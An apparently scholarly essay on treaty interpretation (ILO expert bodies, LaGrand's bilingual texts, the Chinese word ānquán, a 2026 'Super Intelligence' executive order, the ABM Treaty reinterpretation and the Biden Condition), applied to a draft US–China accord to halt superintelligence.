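Under the conclusions, the effect of an expert body's statement depends first on the treaty that set the body up. If the treaty gives the body power to issue binding interpretations, those interpretations bind the parties. States rarely give expert committees this power, though some trade agreements give it to a commission of the parties' own ministers. The ILO's constitution does not give it to the Committee of Experts. It provides for two interpreters, the International Court of Justice and an in-house tribunal that the ILO has never set up.

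A statement can also gain authority from how states respond to it. The Commission says that such a statement may "give rise to, or refer to" an agreement or practice of the parties. If every party accepts the committee's reading, Article 31(3) requires an interpreter to take into account the parties' agreement, which the committee only prompted. The parties must share the understanding and know that they share it. Some of them can accept by staying silent, but only where the circumstances call for a reaction, and the Commission warns against presuming that a state agrees with an expert body's statement because it did not respond. The Court's use of Saint Lucia's silence is hard to reconcile with that warning, although the judges relied on the silence under a different paragraph of Article 31.

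Without such an agreement, the committee's reading is evidence. The Commission's conclusion on expert bodies does not formally cover organs of an international organisation, such as the ILO's committees, but the Court reasoned that these committees do a similar job. It took the phrase "great weight" from its 2010 ruling on the Human Rights Committee and repeated that it has no duty to follow such bodies. In 2021, in the case between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, the Court had declined to follow the committee that monitors the convention on racial discrimination.

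Several judges thought it excessive or premature to give the Committee's statements "great weight". Bhandari preferred "due weight", assessed case by case, because the ILO's system of government, employer and worker representation differs from that of the human rights committees. Tladi doubted the need to assign such statements to Article 32, since the Court had often relied on them without classifying them. Tomka objected that states had "repeatedly and persistently contested" the Committee's position, and that the majority had in effect answered the question about the Committee's competence that the Governing Body had removed.

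The opinion gives a government that dislikes a committee's reading a reason to object, but it limits what objecting can achieve. A few dissenting states were enough to prevent an agreement under Article 31(3)(b), but they lost on the right to strike because the judges could still count the majority's practice and the committee's statements as confirmation.

Advisory opinions do not normally bind anyone, but the ILO's constitution requires the organisation to refer disputes about its conventions to the Court "for decision", and the Governing Body repeated those words in its request. The unions therefore have a good argument that the ILO must now accept this opinion. But the judges declined to determine the "precise content, scope or conditions" of the right to strike, so the Committee's rules on essential services and public servants remain persuasive but non-binding, and employers can go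 on contesting them.

### "Interpret and clarify"

The draft agreement to halt superintelligence would let the research division of its technical body "interpret and clarify" which research is restricted. That is a firmer basis than the Committee of Experts had for its reading of Convention No. 87, but the phrase alone does not make the division's rulings binding. Suppose the division rules that a method for making small models follow instructions would "materially advance" progress toward superintelligence, and neither the United States nor China vetoes the ruling. If laboratories in every member state then stopped using the method because their governments read the agreement the same way, the ruling would come to reflect an agreement among the parties. If one government promptly and publicly objected, the ruling would remain evidence of what the agreement means, perhaps with great weight,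 but that government could still defend its laboratories' work as lawful. Because a suspected breach could quickly lead to sanctions or force under the draft, negotiators should state whether the division's rulings bind, from what date, and how long a government has to object.

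## LaGrand: when two language versions disagree

Ukraine and Russia each cited translations of "assets" to support readings that they also defended on other grounds. The LaGrand case centred on a difference between the English and French texts of one article. The International Court of Justice had to decide whether its own interim orders bind states, and the English text sounds weaker than the French.

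Karl and Walter LaGrand were German nationals whom Arizona sentenced to death in 1984. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations (a different treaty from the one on interpretation) gave them the right to contact a German consulate, but the authorities had not told them this, and Germany did not learn of the case until 1992. Arizona executed Karl in February 1999. Germany sued just before the date set for Walter's execution. On 3 March the court ordered that the United States "should take all measures at its disposal" to prevent the execution while the case was pending. The US government passed the order to Arizona's governor, but the Solicitor General's office told the US Supreme Court that such orders were not binding. The Supreme Court refused to intervene, the governor did not grant a delay, and Arizona executed Walter the same day.

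In *LaGrand (Germany v. United States of America)* (2001), the United States admitted the consular breach but denied that the International Court of Justice's order had created any obligation. Neither the court nor its predecessor had ever ruled on whether such orders were binding, and the judges answered that question in this case.

### The two texts of Article 41

The court's Statute is the treaty that sets out its powers. Under Article 41, the court may take interim steps to preserve each side's rights. The two versions describe those steps differently:

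| | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| What the court does | *indiquer* (indicate) | indicate |
| What should happen to the measures | *doivent être prises* (must be taken) | ought to be taken |
| What the parties receive notice of | *l'indication de ces mesures* (the indication of these measures) | the measures suggested |

The United States argued that drafters who wanted binding measures would have written "order", "must" and "ordered". *Provisional Measures by the ICJ* (2002), a journal article on the case, describes "indicate" as a "rather weak notion". The French text conflicts with the English mainly in using the stronger *doivent* where the English has "ought", since *indiquer* is as neutral as "indicate".

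### How the judges reconciled them

The International Court of Justice first noted that the two texts are equally authentic and that neither the Statute nor the UN Charter has a rule for when the texts diverge. The Court therefore applied Article 33(4) of the Vienna Convention, as customary law, and looked for the meaning that best reconciled the texts in light of the Statute's object and purpose.

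The judges took the Statute's purpose from the court's basic function, which is to settle disputes by binding decisions. Interim measures keep one side from destroying the rights at issue before the judgment, and the judges thought measures a state could ignore would defeat that purpose. They also cited a principle the court's predecessor had recognised in 1939, that the parties to a case must not do anything that would prejudice the coming decision. They concluded that interim orders bind. The word "should" in this order made no difference, because in their view the order "was not a mere exhortation", and they held by thirteen votes to two that the United States had breached it.

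This result reconciles the texts fairly well. "Ought" can express a duty or a suggestion, but *doivent* can hardly express a suggestion, so only a binding reading fits both versions. Oddly, the judges did not make this comparison. They said only that someone might argue for reading "ought" as "must", because French was the original language in 1920.

The judges' argument from purpose is open to question. The United States had pointed out that governments protective of their sovereignty might well accept binding final judgments but give the court less power before that stage. The Statute's general purpose does not exclude such a compromise, and the judges did not answer the point directly.

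### "Order" becomes "indicate"

Article 33(4) applies only after Articles 31 and 32, which suggests looking at the drafting history before reconciling the texts. In LaGrand, however, the judges reached their conclusion first, then said they did not need the drafting history and that it did not preclude their reading.

In 1920 the Brazilian jurist Raul Fernandes, using a 1914 treaty between the United States and Sweden as a model, proposed that the court could "order" (*ordonner*) protective measures. A drafting committee changed the verb to *indiquer*, translated into English as "suggest", and called the measures *cette suggestion*. The jurists later replaced *suggestion* with *indication*, but only in the French. When a League of Nations sub-committee considered the draft, Fernandes asked for *ordonner* again. The sub-committee kept *indiquer*, and its chairman observed that the court had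 no means of executing its decisions. The sub-committee then changed "suggest" to "indicate" and "should" to "ought to" in the first paragraph of the English to match the French, but left "measures suggested" in the second. Governments adopted the article for the present court in 1945 without discussing it.

The record shows that "suggested" was left over from an earlier draft, which explains the discrepancy quite well and makes the word poor evidence that anyone wanted a weaker English text. But the record also shows that the drafting committee had once described the measures as suggestions in both languages, and that delegates twice preferred a softer verb to "order".

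The judges replied that lacking the means to enforce a decision is different from lacking the power to make a binding one. That is correct, since the court's final judgments are binding even though it cannot enforce them. The chairman may still have meant that a court without such means should not give orders at all. As in Qatar v. Bahrain, the drafters had dropped wording that would have settled the question, and the judges declined to infer that the drafters intended the opposite of what they had dropped. The judges also set an easy test, requiring only that the drafting history not rule out their reading.

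### One Chinese word for safety and security

Suppose the United States and China sign an accord in English and Chinese under which each must "take effective measures to ensure AI safety". The Chinese text would almost certainly use *ānquán*. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that in English "safety" refers to preventing harm in general and "security" often implies an adversary, whereas Chinese uses *ānquán* for both. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a plain Chinese translation would have stayed the same.

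Official translators have rendered *ānquán* as both "safety" and "security". TC260, a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee, provided the English text of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). It translates *ānquán* as "safety" in the title and "security" in the first principle, which puts "equal emphasis on development and security". One heading reads "Safety and security risks", where the two English words probably translate a single Chinese one. The newsletter AI Safety in China also uses both words in its account of a Politburo meeting that classed AI risks under "public security", alongside "production safety". The Chinese for both phrases contains *ānquán*.

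The difference matters because the Chinese category covers more than an American negotiator would expect to find under AI safety. TC260 lists the risk that AI will try to seize control from humans, which the negotiator would expect, but also foreign export restrictions that disrupt the supply of chips and AI-generated content that threatens "ideological security". A second version of the framework came out in September 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* included a bilingual edition. Negotiators could use it to check how the translators rendered the word each time.

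Under the invented accord, China could argue that American limits on chip exports create an *ānquán* risk that the United States has promised to address. The United States would reply that no English speaker would call an export control a safety hazard. The roles might reverse if hackers stole a model's parameters from a Chinese laboratory. The United States could then rely on the Chinese text to complain that China had failed to secure the model, and China could rely on the English text to answer that "safety" means preventing accidents.

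An interpreter would start by presuming that the two words mean the same thing and look to the context. If the accord's preamble mentioned only loss of control and its annex listed only tests of model behaviour, *ānquán* would probably mean "safety" in the narrow sense. If the context did not settle the meaning, one approach would be to take the meaning that both words can bear, which is again the narrower one. The Permanent Court of International Justice did this in a 1924 case about concessions in Palestine, but the International Law Commission doubted that the Court had meant to lay down a general rule. In LaGrand, by contrast, the judges chose the more demanding reading because they thought the treaty's purpose required it. China could make a similar argument if the preamble included the phrase "common security".

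Better translation would not remove the whole disagreement, because two governments could agree on an English equivalent for *ānquán* and still disagree about whether political censorship makes AI safer. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), a critical account, argues that key aspects of the Chinese state's view of AI safety and security are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

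### "Super Intelligence" and the ordinary meaning of a ban

American officials have created a similar problem within English. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies, as far as the law permits, to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in correspondence, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents. Hindustan Times printed the full text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

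The order gives the new term the existing statutory meaning of AI. U.S. Code's *Definitions* describes AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, so a program that recommends films would qualify. But when Trump began promoting the name, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that it was already a term of art. Researchers use it for AI far beyond human ability.

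Suppose a treaty bans the development of "superintelligence" without defining it. Under the word's new official American meaning, the treaty would ban software that recommends films. No government would have intended that, and the context and purpose of almost any such treaty would rule it out. The broad meaning is more plausible in a milder clause. If the parties had to notify each other of "serious superintelligence incidents", a failure in an ordinary chatbot would count under the American meaning but not under the one researchers use, and neither result would be absurd.

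Interpreters usually give a treaty's words the meaning they had when the parties concluded it, so a later American order could not by itself widen a ban signed in 2025. But in a 2009 case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that the meaning of a generic term in a treaty of unlimited duration may change over time. The term in that case was the Spanish word for commerce. A government could argue that "superintelligence" is generic too, though it would need evidence that usage had changed among the parties and not only in the United States.

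For a treaty signed now, both usages exist, and a government that wanted the American one would probably have to prove it as a special meaning under Article 31(4). The order would be weak proof, because its definition applies "for purposes of this order" and one state's vocabulary does not show what another state intended. Proving that China knew of the American usage would not prove that China agreed to it, though China could hardly claim to be unaware of it. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump promoted the term at the UN General Assembly and that a White House official used it in the Security Council the next day.

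The burden of proof could shift if the new usage spreads. In November Trump said the US securities regulator would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) noted that a binding rule might face a free speech challenge, and that it was unclear how far technology executives would follow. Congress could also add a third meaning. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that only Congress can enact one and that the proposal may not be public.

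The order may damage the drafting history more than the treaty text. American position papers and drafts would use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, while other delegations would use it for something that does not yet exist. A minute recording general support for "limits on superintelligence" would be nearly useless. The Chinese text might help, since Chinese has separate terms for artificial intelligence (*réngōng zhìnéng*) and superintelligence (*chāojí zhìnéng*), but a translator working literally from an American draft would copy the confusion.

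A definition in the treaty largely solves the problem. The draft agreement to halt superintelligence has one, based on the ability to destroy humanity. The order requires the new terms only as far as the law permits, so it should not stop American officials from using the treaty's wording.

### What a language clause can fix

Articles I to XIV of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement contain no language clause. If the United States and China adopted the text in English and Chinese without adding one, the default rules in Article 33 of the Vienna Convention would apply, as they did in LaGrand. The Chinese version would be hard to write because *ānquán* can mean both "safety" and "security", and the draft uses the two words differently. It makes the emergency power over thresholds depend on a "security risk", lets the technical body pause a training run until it considers it "safe" to proceed,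 and provides for emergency chip transfers "for safety or security reasons". If the Chinese text used *ānquán* in all three places, the emergency power would extend to accidents, and a laboratory's poor defences against hackers could more easily justify continuing a pause.

Making English the only authentic language would remove the discrepancy and require little drafting. It would be politically difficult, because China would have to accept that only a text in its rival's language defines its obligations. Chinese officials and companies would also work every day from a translation with no legal force. The change would not help with "superintelligence", because the competing meanings are both English.

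If a treaty specifies which text prevails, both governments can still have an authentic version in their own language. China and Germany did this in their 2003 investment treaty, with English prevailing over Chinese and German. English was neutral between those two countries but would not be between China and the United States. A third language such as French would be neutral, but few of the engineers advising either side could check the text, and its technical terms might create new doubts about meaning.

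The parties could agree on a bilingual glossary, attach it to the treaty, and state that it binds them. The glossary could follow the Chinese documents of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which use *ānquán* for nuclear safety and *ānbǎo*, a word closer to "protection", for nuclear security. It could also state whether "safety" includes the supply of chips or the political content of a model's answers, and define "superintelligence" regardless of how either government uses the word at home.

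The glossary would lengthen negotiations, since each entry may reopen a dispute that the vague word had hidden. It would also need an update procedure, because AI vocabulary changes quickly, and any update could alter the obligations. It still looks like the best choice for an accord between these two governments, with both languages equally authentic.

The dispute in LaGrand was about ordinary verbs, so a glossary of technical terms would not have prevented it. Chinese poses the same risk, because *yīng* can translate either "shall" or "should". To prevent such a dispute, lawyers fluent in both languages would have to compare the two texts clause by clause before signature and agree which verbs create duties. Lawyers who did this in 1920 would probably have noticed that "suggested" no longer matched the French.

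## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty: a secret record used to loosen a ban

The drafting history in LaGrand was public, and judges decided how much weight to give it. In the dispute over the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (the ABM Treaty), the US government used its own classified files to argue that a ban in the treaty was looser than the government had long said. No court ever ruled on that argument.

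The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty to limit defences against long-range nuclear missiles. The reasoning, as De Tar (1988) explains in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*, was that neither country would start a nuclear war while exposed to retaliation, and a missile shield might remove that exposure. A shield would also give the other side a reason to build more missiles, as Henry Kissinger told members of Congress in a June 1972 briefing quoted by the National Security Archive. The treaty allowed each country two small land-based defensive sites, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one.

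In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a national defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) paid for research on lasers, particle beams and rockets that could work from space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on a television talk show that the ABM Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test defences based on "new physical concepts". According to Harbour (1989), *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, the announcement surprised even the Secretary of State, George Shultz. After protests from Congress and NATO allies, Shultz said on 14 October that the new reading of the treaty was "fully justified" but that SDI would keep to the old one.

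### What the treaty said about new technology

Article II describes an ABM system as one meant "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", or parts of them, in flight. After a comma, it adds "currently consisting of" and lists three components: interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In Article V, each country agrees "not to develop, test, or deploy ABM systems or components" that are based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile platforms on land. Article III bans all deployment except that of the listed components at the permitted sites.

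Agreed Statement D, which the negotiators adopted with the treaty, covers ABM systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. If either country created such systems, with components that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, the two countries would have to discuss specific limits and agree on an amendment. The statement's stated purpose is to ensure that both countries keep to Article III's limits on deployment.

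The two camps agreed about most of what this meant for new technology:

| Activity | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying new-technology defences | Banned without an amendment | Banned without an amendment |
| Developing and testing them at fixed sites on land | Allowed | Allowed |
| Developing and testing them in space or on mobile platforms | Banned | Allowed |

The case for the broad reading starts from Agreed Statement D. If "ABM systems" in Article II already covered every future technology, Article III alone would ban the deployment of lasers, and the statement would be redundant. In *Weighing the Evidence*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that supported SDI, Holmes and Weinrod (1987) add that the statement mentions only deployment, although the negotiators wrote "develop" and "test" elsewhere when they wanted to restrict those too. They conclude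 that Article II lists every system that Article V restricts, and that only Agreed Statement D covers new technology.

Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee also argued, in findings that appear in the Congressional Record's *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), that the drafters of Article V were probably thinking only of missiles, because the article bans launchers that reload rapidly but has no matching rule for lasers, which can fire continuously. The staff added that an interpreter should not read a treaty as permanently limiting a state's right of self-defence if a less restrictive reading is available.

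The case for the narrow reading starts from the word "currently", since a list of what systems consist of now implies that they may later consist of something else. Harbour adds that the comma makes the list a description of ABM systems rather than a limit on them, though she admits this may be a very fine point. A much stronger argument is that Agreed Statement D uses Article V's own terms, "ABM systems" and "components", for the future devices. If a laser can be an ABM system in the statement, it is hard to see why it would not be one in Article V.

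The treaty's purpose also supports the narrow reading. A ban on testing in space gave each country a long warning before the other could build a nationwide missile defense. Under the broad reading, either country could have put any number of lasers in orbit by calling them tests.

The narrow reading is clearly better, although the argument about redundancy has some force. Agreed Statement D partly repeats Article III, but the purpose stated in its opening words is to reinforce that article. It also adds a test for when a device counts as a component. A laser that could replace an interceptor would count, but a sensor that merely helped a radar would not. *Constitutional Bait and Switch* (Koplow, 1989) reports that Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser and the main advocate of the broad reading, conceded that the narrow one was "plausible" but thought it had "serious shortcomings".

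### Rockets, lasers and "other physical principles"

The negotiators never defined "other physical principles", and within fifteen years the phrase caused a second dispute. Some of SDI's most promising early weapons were small rockets that would be carried on orbiting platforms and destroy a missile by hitting it. Holmes and Weinrod argued that these were a new technology. The interceptors of 1972 were guided by radar and carried nuclear warheads, whereas the new ones would use infrared sensors and the force of impact.

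This argument would have counted almost any improvement as a new physical principle. Paul Nitze, a negotiator of the treaty who supported the broad reading, rejected it because engineers in 1972 already understood how such rockets would work. Harbour also records that both camps accepted a ban on testing interceptor missiles in space. The broad reading would therefore have helped little with the weapon that SDI's managers hoped to deploy first.

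According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Velikhov suggested to Nitze that the two governments set a measurable threshold. Lasers below a certain brightness would be free for research, while brighter ones could be tested on the ground but not in space. Particle beams might need a different threshold that also accounted for their energy. Lawyers would not have had to decide what a physical principle is, but engineers would still have had to choose a number for weapons that nobody had built, and revise it as they learned more.

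### Two studies of the same files

Sofaer needed more than the text, so he turned to the American files from the 1971 and 1972 talks. He finished his first study in about two and a half weeks and consulted only one of the treaty's negotiators, Nitze. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*, the administration's lawyers found that the United States had proposed a ban on exotic weapons and the Soviets had refused. In May 1987 Sofaer gave Congress a longer study, which also found that the text and the negotiations justified the broad reading.

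By then the administration had let senators read the files in a guarded room in the Capitol. Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, studied them and concluded that the Soviets had accepted the narrow reading. Much of the disagreement was about two exchanges.

The first concerned Article V. In August 1971 the American delegation, on President Nixon's instructions, proposed a ban on mobile interceptors, launchers, radars and "other devices to perform the functions of these components". The Soviets answered with a draft that left out "other devices" and referred to "ABM systems and their components". Although the change alone looks like a refusal, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov agreed at a meeting on 15 September, according to the American notes, that his wording covered "any type of present or future components". Sofaer replied that Karpov could have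 meant better versions of the existing components, such as faster interceptors. That is possible, but "any type" is an odd way to describe improved versions of the same components.

The second exchange concerned the definition in Article II, where the Soviets wanted in December 1971 to list the three components. Raymond Garthoff, for the Americans, reminded them that both sides expected future systems and suggested putting "currently consisting of" before the list. The Soviets agreed the next day but said that some of their colleagues had objected strongly. Garthoff had also assured them that other provisions would determine what limits applied to future systems. The Republican staff argued that the Soviets had accepted "currently" because of this assurance, and that the word by itself therefore restricted nothing. Nunn's side read the assurance as covering only whether the parties could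 deploy new systems at fixed sites. The timing supports Nunn, because the delegations had provisionally agreed on the mobile ban in September and were still arguing about fixed sites in December.

A government paper in the State Department's historical series describes two groups of lawyers who disagreed about Agreed Statement D. It also reports that the Americans had sought strict controls on futuristic systems and that the Soviets had resisted. Both statements are fair, but the Soviets may have resisted the controls at first and accepted them later.

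Sofaer's study had other weaknesses. William Sims, the State Department lawyer who compiled the files for him, thought they strongly supported the narrow reading and resigned over the issue. The senior American negotiators other than Nitze also favored the narrow reading, and Nitze had defended it in public as late as May 1985. This evidence is not conclusive, since negotiators may remember winning more than they did, but Nunn's account fits the documents better than Sofaer's.

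### What one government's files can prove

The files contained cables, instructions and notes of conversations, all written by Americans for other Americans. In *The Treaty Power*, Joseph Biden and John Ritch even say that there is no such thing as a negotiating record. Their account is partisan, since Biden was then a senator leading the opposition to Sofaer's constitutional argument and Ritch worked for the Foreign Relations Committee, but they have a good example. In March 1987, seventeen months after the administration had announced a reading of the treaty that it based on the record, Sofaer testified that boxes of documents were still arriving at his office.

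Nixon's instructions prove what his government wanted. Meeting notes are decent evidence of what people said, especially when the note-taker wrote them the same day, without knowing that anyone would argue about them in 1985. But they are poor evidence of what the Soviets privately intended, which Sofaer's argument depended on. The Soviets also had no chance to correct the notes, and they could not answer them in detail while the files stayed classified.

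The weight of a government's internal papers also depends on whether they help that government. In September 1971 the American delegation reported to Washington that it had agreed on language about mobile systems that covered future components. That cable is strong evidence against the United States because it records how the Americans understood the deal before anyone had a reason to regret it. Sofaer, however, was using American papers to release the United States from an obligation. If that were allowed, a government could escape almost any obligation by searching its own archive.

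Even a public statement by one side may not show what both sides intended. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union also signed an agreement on offensive missiles, which restricted "heavy" ones. Koplow recounts that the Americans proposed to define these as missiles above seventy cubic metres, and the Soviets refused. The Americans then formally stated their own view and published it alongside the agreement. When the Soviets began testing the SS-19, which was between the old light and heavy missiles in size, some members of Congress felt that the administration had misled them. The United States eventually acknowledged that the Soviets had not broken any rule, because they had never accepted the American definition.

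Biden and Ritch claim that internal memoranda have "virtually no standing" in international law. This is a little too strong, because the International Court of Justice has sometimes considered one state's papers. But the notes that mattered most in this dispute recorded exchanges between the two sides. The best way to test them would have been to compare them with the Soviet notes, which neither study could do.

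### What the two governments said and did after 1972

The Vienna Convention puts the parties' shared practice ahead of drafting history, but Sofaer examined the drafting history first. He did not finish his study of the parties' later practice until almost two years after McFarlane's announcement.

Both countries had kept to the narrow reading for fifteen years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. The Republican staff rightly objected that this alone proved little, because neither country had a space laser to test, so not testing one didn't show what either believed the law required.

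The two governments' statements are more useful. Biden and Ritch point out that the Reagan administration's own annual reports to Congress had described the treaty in the narrow sense. The Republican staff suggested that the officials responsible had either forgotten that the Soviets never agreed to that reading or were using the reports to try to secure what the negotiators had failed to win. No evidence supports the second explanation, and the first is hard to believe because the treaty's negotiators were still giving speeches about it.

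The most telling Soviet remark came in 1976, during talks on a later treaty. An American proposed using "currently" in a definition, as the ABM Treaty had. Karpov answered that the word suited the ABM Treaty because that treaty had no end date. His answer makes sense only if "currently" was meant to make the definition cover future technology. In June 1985, four months before McFarlane's announcement, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, wrote in *Pravda* that Article V banned the testing of laser and beam weapons in space. In October he called the new American reading a "deliberate deceit".

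Supporters of the broad reading cited Andrei Grechko, the Soviet defence minister, who said in 1972 that the treaty placed no limits on research and experimental work on missile defence. But Grechko did not mention space or lasers, and the treaty did allow such work at fixed sites. The Republican staff argued more convincingly that the Soviets published nothing about Agreed Statement D between 1972 and June 1985, and began to insist on the narrow reading only when it would hamper SDI. The Soviets certainly had that motive, but it is hard to explain the 1976 remark that way, since Reagan was not yet president.

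The Soviet reasoning did not always match the American version of the narrow reading. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on later talks quotes a memorandum in which Nitze passed on a colleague's account of the Soviet view, which was that Article II defined the systems the treaty permitted and everything else was illegal. This view treats Article II as a closed list, much as Sofaer did, but still results in a ban. So until 1985 the two governments had agreed on what they could not test in space, but perhaps not on which words in the treaty banned it.

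By 1985 the Soviets held that the treaty banned testing lasers in orbit, and only the United States, whose delegation had proposed the ban, denied having accepted it. Sofaer's concern about the Soviets would have been serious if they had instead claimed the right to run such tests while the United States held back.

### May a president depart from what the Senate was told?

An American president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent. In 1972 the Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, after hearings in which officials explained what it meant. Sofaer at first claimed that those hearings supported the broad reading. When senators showed that his study had left out important testimony, he blamed "young lawyers" on his staff and argued instead that the testimony was mixed.

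The officials' statements were mixed only in a weak sense. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, told senators in a written answer about lasers that the treaty banned developing and testing space-based systems but did not limit the development and testing of lasers at fixed sites on land. William Rogers, the Secretary of State, wrote that the treaty would not permit the "deployment" of new kinds of system, and did not mention testing. Holmes and Weinrod rely on that omission, but it does not contradict Laird's answer.

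The Republican staff were more persuasive in arguing that the senators had cared little about future systems. Of the 88 who voted for the treaty, only Hiram Fong and Strom Thurmond mentioned the development of such systems in the floor debate. Fong thought the treaty allowed it, and Thurmond thought the treaty banned it. James Buckley complained that the treaty would prevent work on space lasers, but he was one of the two senators who voted no.

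This history mattered because of a legal theory that its opponents called the Sofaer Doctrine. The White House stated it most clearly in a March 1988 letter, writing that an explanation given to the Senate would bind later presidents only if the Senate had generally understood it, clearly intended it and relied on it when consenting. The ABM Treaty would almost certainly fail the reliance condition, since hardly any senator had based a vote on space lasers. At a hearing a year before the letter, Sofaer had testified more bluntly that the Senate consents to the treaty that was made, "irrespective of the explanations" it receives. He later said he had meant only that those explanations do not bind the other country.

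He was right in that limited sense. The Republican staff cited Supreme Court cases from around 1900 for the rule that a condition the Senate never communicates to the other party does not bind it. A cabinet secretary's testimony to a congressional committee therefore cannot add to Soviet obligations.

The doctrine was weak on the separate question of American domestic law. The Foreign Relations Committee argued that the Senate cannot consent to something it did not understand, and that it normally understands a treaty as the executive has explained it. Biden and Ritch add that senators spend their time on the disputed clauses and let the others pass. A test that requires proof of intention and reliance would therefore give the least protection to the points everyone had agreed on. Koplow reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that once the president and the Senate have together given a treaty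 a settled meaning in American law, neither can change it alone.

### The Biden Condition

Congress first used its control of spending to limit SDI. A defence law for 1988 and 1989 allowed only tests on an earlier published list. Koplow notes that the law did not mention the narrow reading, as a compromise with the White House, but everyone agreed that the listed tests complied with that reading.

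The Senate then had to vote on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (the INF Treaty) of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. Senators wanted an assurance that no president would later reinterpret it. They attached a condition to their consent, known as the Biden Condition, which requires the United States to interpret the treaty according to the "common understanding" that the president and the Senate shared when the Senate consented. It gives the sources of that understanding in order:

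1. The text of the treaty and the provisions of the Senate's resolution of ratification.
2. The "authoritative representations" that the president and his representatives made to the Senate and its committees about the text's meaning and legal effect.

The United States may not adopt or agree to a different interpretation unless the Senate consents to a new treaty or protocol, or Congress passes a law. If the president and the Senate reached no common understanding on a point, the United States interprets it under American law.

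The list omits negotiating files. Some senators had demanded to see those for the INF Treaty, and the administration had handed them over. The committee advised against doing this routinely, because negotiators who expected their files to be read would be less candid and more inclined to posture. It also said that the files should not count where they conflicted with what the executive had told the Senate. The list omits subsequent practice as well. The Vienna Convention includes both, with subsequent practice in its general rule of interpretation and preparatory work as a supplementary means.

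Opponents said the condition could produce two treaties. If officials gave the Senate a stricter account than the other country had accepted, American law would hold the United States to limits that its rival could ignore. Biden and Ritch reply that Sofaer and his allies never found a real example, and that a careful government will tell the Senate and the other country the same thing. If the accounts did conflict, the United States could negotiate or withdraw. The dispute over heavy missiles suggests that Biden and Ritch were too confident. Officials had left senators with an impression that the Soviets did not share, although in that case the United States received less than senators expected rather than owing more. A domestic condition could not have resolved that disagreement, and could at most have encouraged officials to explain it more plainly.

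A second objection was that any careless remark by an official would become law. The committee answered that the testimony is only evidence of the common understanding, that the condition covers only authoritative statements about the meaning of the text, and that a "rule of reason" applies when statements conflict. People can still argue about who is authoritative, but a three-part test of what a hundred senators had intended would have left much more to argue about.

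President Reagan raised a third objection after he had ratified the treaty. He wrote to the Senate on 10 June 1988 that a condition could not alter the Constitution's allocation of rights and duties. Claiborne Pell, the committee's chairman, replied that the condition only restated that allocation. He added that the president's power to ratify came from the Senate's resolution, so the president had to accept its conditions.

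A less noticed drawback of the Biden Condition is that it slows down two governments that want to fix a badly working clause by agreeing to read it differently. International law gives such an agreement great weight, but under the condition a president needs the approval of the Senate or Congress before making one. The committee had such agreements in mind, and gave the example of a later president and Mikhail Gorbachev agreeing on a new meaning that contradicted what the Senate had heard. The delay is tolerable for a treaty about counting missiles, but it would be harder to accept in one whose technical terms need frequent adjustment.

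The Senate adopted the condition on 26 May 1988 by 72 votes to 27. Shortly before the vote, William Cohen, a Republican, had suggested the clause about points on which there was no common understanding, which gave members of the president's party a way to support the condition. Arlen Specter then proposed writing Sofaer's three tests into the condition, but the Senate rejected this by 67 to 30. The Senate approved the INF Treaty the next day by 93 to 5.

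### How the dispute ended

The administration never carried out a test that it could justify only under the broad reading. But the broad reading contributed to the split between Reagan and Gorbachev at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986, and for several years the Soviets refused to sign an agreement on long-range missiles until the two sides settled what the ABM Treaty meant. They dropped that demand in September 1989. President George H. W. Bush kept the broad reading as official policy, while Congress renewed the spending limits.

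In July 1993 the Clinton administration told the Senate that the narrow reading was correct. The United States left the treaty in June 2002, after giving the six months' notice the text required. Reagan could also have withdrawn, which would have been a more honest way to pursue a defence that the treaty was written to prevent. He would then have had to publicly justify the decision, which may be why reinterpretation was attractive.

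No tribunal tested either study. The broad reading lost because the Soviets would not accept it and because the Senate controlled funding and consent to treaties. The Senate has continued to use conditions to define what arms treaties mean, including New START in 2010.

### A learning method that the treaty does not list

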